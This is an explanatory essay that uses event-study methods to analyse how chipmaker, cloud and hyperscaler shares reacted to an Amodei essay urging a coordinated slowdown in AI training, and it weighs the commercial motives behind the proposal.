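An event study measures how much a piece of news changed the value of a share. Eugene Fama, Lawrence Fisher, Michael Jensen and Richard Roll made the method famous in 1969 with a paper on stock splits. The researcher first takes the share's daily returns over several months before the news and estimates how they moved with the market:

normal return = α + β × market return

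Here α is the share's average daily drift and β is how strongly it responds to the market. A share with a β of 2 tends to fall 2 percent when the market falls 1 percent. To find the abnormal return, the researcher puts the market's return on the day of the news into the formula and subtracts the result from the share's actual return.

Suppose a share has an α of 0.1 percent and a β of 2. The S&P 500 index of large US companies fell 0.48 percent on September 14, so the share's normal return was 0.1 − (2 × 0.48), or about −0.9 percent. If the share fell 3.4 percent, its abnormal return was −2.5 percent.

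The last step is to compare that number with the share's ordinary unexplained movements. If the share often moves 2 percent in a day for no apparent reason, an abnormal return of −2.5 percent is weak evidence. Averaging across a group of companies helps because much of the noise cancels out. It helps less when the companies are in the same business, since ten chipmakers whose shares always rise and fall together provide much less evidence than ten unrelated companies.

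### What prices did on September 14

Chipmakers fell much further than the market. The table shows the abnormal return for two plausible values of β. It omits α and uses closing prices from Yicai and the Korean news site inews24 (2026).

| Share or index | Actual return | Abnormal return if β is 1 | Abnormal return if β is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −3.4% | −2.9% | −2.4% |
| AMD | −4.4% | −3.9% | −3.4% |
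| Broadcom | −4.8% | −4.3% | −3.8% |
| Micron | −5.3% | −4.8% | −4.3% |
| Intel | −5.6% | −5.1% | −4.6% |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | −5.9% | −5.4% | −4.9% |

The choice of β makes little difference because the market barely moved. The true abnormal losses were probably somewhat larger than the table shows, because Nvidia is so big that its fall pulled down the S&P 500. Choe (2026) reported in *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* that more shares in the index rose than fell.

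Companies further up the supply chain lost even more. ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, lost 7.3 percent, and in Europe Soitec, which supplies materials to chipmakers, lost 12.6 percent. These companies sell mainly to customers that are expanding, so a small cut in planned growth can remove a large share of their orders.

Shares in three of the largest chip buyers rose instead. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, found Alphabet up almost 2 percent that morning, Microsoft up 1.6 percent and Meta up about 1.4 percent, while Amazon was down about 1.6 percent. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell as much as 1.3 percent early in the day, so Amazon's fall was close to normal and the other three had positive abnormal returns.

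These are morning prices, while the chipmakers' are closing prices, so the two sets aren't exactly comparable. The gains probably lasted, though. The S&P 500's communication services sector, whose biggest companies are Alphabet and Meta, closed up 2.79 percent, more than any other sector, while the technology sector fell 1.67 percent, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026).

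Neocloud stocks fell along with chipmaker stocks. Insider Monkey's *Bernstein Flags CoreWeave as Most Exposed to an AI Training Slowdown* described a sharp selloff among neoclouds and data center companies, and reported that the research firm Bernstein thought CoreWeave had the most to lose if training slowed. CoreWeave's accounts support Bernstein's view, since the company was earning far too little to cover its interest.

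Data center bonds would be a useful addition, because lenders might mind slower AI development less than shareholders do. But many of these bonds trade too rarely to have a reliable price on a particular day. For the rest, a researcher would have to look at the gap between their yields and those of US government bonds. If a government bond's yield rose by 0.05 percentage points that day and a data center bond's by 0.15, only the 0.10-point difference could reflect news about AI.

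Chip sellers lost value, as did companies that borrow to buy chips, while most cash-rich buyers gained.

### Why would the buyers gain?

Gil Luria, who leads technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that if progress slowed, the hyperscalers would stop building data centers "and just digest what they have". Their revenue could keep growing while their capital spending fell, as happened at Amazon when it stopped adding warehouses after the pandemic. If the four largest buyers cut their planned 2026 spending by a fifth, they would have roughly $146 billion more cash a year.

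Luria's explanation fits both halves of the price pattern, but it understates how hard it would be to stop. Google's purchase commitments alone equaled about three and a half years of spending at its 2026 rate, and Microsoft had signed large leases that had not yet begun. Unless they could renegotiate, both companies would have to keep paying for capacity they no longer wanted. Yet Alphabet's shares gained the most of the four that morning, so either investors gave the contracts little weight or something else was raising its share price.

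Dan Ives, a technology analyst, expected Meta, software companies and other developers to use any delay at OpenAI and Anthropic to catch up. That would explain why Meta and Alphabet rose, but not why the chipmakers fell, because developers rushing to catch up would buy more chips. Ives did not think spending on chips was in danger.

A cloud company with many older chips could also gain if those chips kept their value for longer, though none of the analysts gave this as the reason for the day's gains. Lower spending on new chips would matter much more to a hyperscaler in the first few years.

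### What else moved prices

Amodei's effect on AI shares on September 14 is hard to separate from that of other events. The yield on ten-year US government bonds briefly passed 5 percent that day, its highest since October 2023, and traders put the chance of an interest rate increase that week at around 90 percent. Oil rose after Saudi Arabia shut a major pipeline. Higher rates alone could explain a fall in AI shares.

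Interest rates explain the differences between groups less well. Nvidia and Alphabet both earn enormous profits and have little need to borrow on harsh terms, yet one stock fell and the other rose. Neoclouds are harder to interpret because they depend on new loans, so higher rates would hurt them even without a call for a slowdown.

In an interview published that Saturday, Altman said OpenAI would probably not sell shares to the public until 2027. Shares of SoftBank, one of OpenAI's biggest investors, fell 10.7 percent in Tokyo on Monday. The drop could reflect both the slowdown and the longer wait for cash, and an event study of a single day can't separate the two effects.

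Nvidia's shares were already falling before Amodei published his essay. They lost 8.3 percent over the five trading days that ended on September 14, including about 5.1 percent in the first four. Investors had been worrying that AI shares were too expensive, and Coxon resigned during the same period. The one-day figures understate the effect of the safety warnings if some traders had already sold because of them, but overstate it if part of Monday's fall continued a decline that had other causes.

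A longer period would not solve this, because it would include more unrelated news. By mid-October, shares of Oracle and neoclouds were falling over concerns about CoreWeave's debt, as the title of Deutscher (2026), *Shares of Oracle, neoclouds drop on CoreWeave debt concerns*, indicates.

Shares in the cybersecurity companies CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Okta rose between 12 and 14 percent that day, according to *US-Börsen schließen mit eingedämmten Verlusten* (2026), a report by the Austrian news agency APA. Buyers were probably reacting to Amodei's warning about attacks by AI agents, which gave them a reason to buy even if they expected no slowdown. The day's share prices therefore combine investors' reactions to two parts of the same essay, the warning and the possible slowdown.

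### How much of a slowdown did investors expect?

Many investors doubted that a slowdown would happen. Luria pointed out that no laboratory had announced a moratorium on training and said, "Until they say that, they're not actually slowing down." On Sunday, before US markets opened, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Warning May Weigh on Chips, But Trade Seen Intact* (2026) reported that UBS analyst Timothy Arcuri called the debate a significant new risk for chipmakers but did not expect a fundamental slowdown, because the leading laboratories had recently launched large infrastructure investments.

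Share prices fall less when traders doubt that a slowdown will happen. The fall is roughly the expected loss multiplied by the chance that it happens. If the semiconductor index lost 5 percent because traders raised the chance of a serious slowdown by 10 percentage points, they expected such a slowdown to halve the value of the chipmakers. If they raised it by 25 points, they expected a loss of 20 percent. Prices alone can't show which is closer to what traders believed.

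A rough check is possible for Nvidia. The two-year training limit in the earlier example would cost the company about $69 billion in gross profit, while the abnormal fall of 2.4 percent in its share price took about $126 billion off its market value. The fall exceeded the full cost of that limit even though hardly anyone thought a limit was certain, so investors must have feared a longer slowdown, expected slower growth afterward, or been reacting to other news.

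Investors may also have confused slower growth in AI capabilities with slower adoption of AI. Bernstein told clients not to worry too much, because slowing is not the same as pausing and most demand for AI chips now comes from running models, not training them, according to the Chinese news magazine Caixin (2026). Chips were still in short supply. If Bernstein was right, the market overreacted, and Nvidia would sell nearly as many chips to customers using existing models.

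Emmanuel Cau, a strategist at Barclays, said investors were asking whether greater safety would mean less capital spending and slower growth. The gains in Alphabet and Microsoft shares suggest that investors expected spending on AI to slow more than its use. The opposite view is that slower progress in models would eventually slow adoption, since people adopt AI partly because it keeps getting better. But if investors had expected adoption to suffer, Alphabet and Microsoft should have fallen too, because both sell AI services. Bernstein's warning about CoreWeave shows that the difference between spending and use matters even among sellers of computing, because a neocloud whose tenants mainly train models would be in a worse position than one whose tenants mainly serve customers.

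### Why developers might want to slow down together

A developer can profit from slowing down with its rivals even if it would not want to slow down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore favor a joint slowdown even though each owes its suppliers about a trillion dollars on the broadest counts. Suppose two developers share a market worth $100 billion a year, and each can spend $30 billion on training to race ahead or $10 billion to go slowly. If only one races, it takes $80 billion of the sales.

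| | If the rival races | If the rival goes slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from racing | $20 billion | $50 billion |
| Profit from going slowly | $10 billion | $40 billion |

Each developer earns more by racing, whatever the other does, yet both would earn twice as much if neither raced than if both did. Neither can trust the other to keep an agreement not to race, because breaking it would bring in another $10 billion. A developer in this position would therefore want a government to enforce the agreement.

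A slower pace would also give each model longer to earn back its cost. If a model costs $4 billion to train and brings in $500 million a month after running costs, its developer loses $1 billion if a better model replaces it after six months but makes $2 billion if it lasts a year. A developer that slowed down alone would not get the extra six months, because customers would switch to a rival's newer model.

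Fixed commitments weaken the argument. A company that has already promised to pay for $30 billion of computing saves nothing by training less unless it can use the computing for something else. While chips are scarce, it could serve more customers or rent out the spare computing. But if every developer did this at the same time, rental prices would fall. Developers would recover only part of their money, and CoreWeave and other providers with short contracts would lose income. That loss may be part of what the providers' shareholders feared.

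Whether a joint slowdown restrains rivals depends on its design. If every company may improve its models only at a certain rate, the leader stays ahead, which would have suited Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. If the limit applies only to models above a certain level, everyone else catches up, as Ives predicted. Chinese developers are a problem under either design. One, Z.AI, raised $5 billion that weekend. Amodei wants to seek an agreement with China while keeping the limits on chip exports, and in November he backed the three chip bills headed for the defense bill. That policy would protect American developers' lead as well as their safety work.

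Amodei openly acknowledged the commercial side, writing that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". According to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), Anthropic has said that a pause by a single laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider discussion that the world needs. Anthropic gave investors a related warning about competitors outside the West in its prospectus. Anyone worried about both safety and market share would want to slow down only if others did too, so setting that condition does not show which worry came first.

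### Sincerity and its price

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is worried but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares. Elsewhere, Karpf described Amodei as concerned about AI but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". The criticism is fair because a public company answers to more people who want growth, and Anthropic was still adding to its computing commitments in October. But a chief executive who cared only about the sale would probably not have warned of catastrophe and caused AI shares to fall two months before it.

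The November essay is harder to explain by financial interest. In June 2025 Amodei had proposed a federal transparency law that could replace state laws. Now he wrote that a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as also saying that complying with the federal law should not protect developers from lawsuits. A company trying to profit from regulation would want a single national rule that shielded those who followed it from liability. Anthropic's chief executive instead moved toward stricter rules while the company's financial obligations grew steeply.

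A commercial benefit would remain even under this test. Amodei wrote that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of its reputation for responsible practices, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Because skilled researchers are valuable, this hiring advantage makes up for part of what Anthropic gives up for safety. Mowshowitz, who supports much of the proposal, thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company and sometimes doesn't.

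Altman's agreement is harder to assess because OpenAI has changed less. The company loses money, needs new investors who expect growth, and had more to gain than Anthropic from a rule that stopped the leader from pulling away. Admitting evaluators, as it promised, would cost little compared with its computing bills. A limit on training speed would cost it far more, and no law yet requires either company to accept one.
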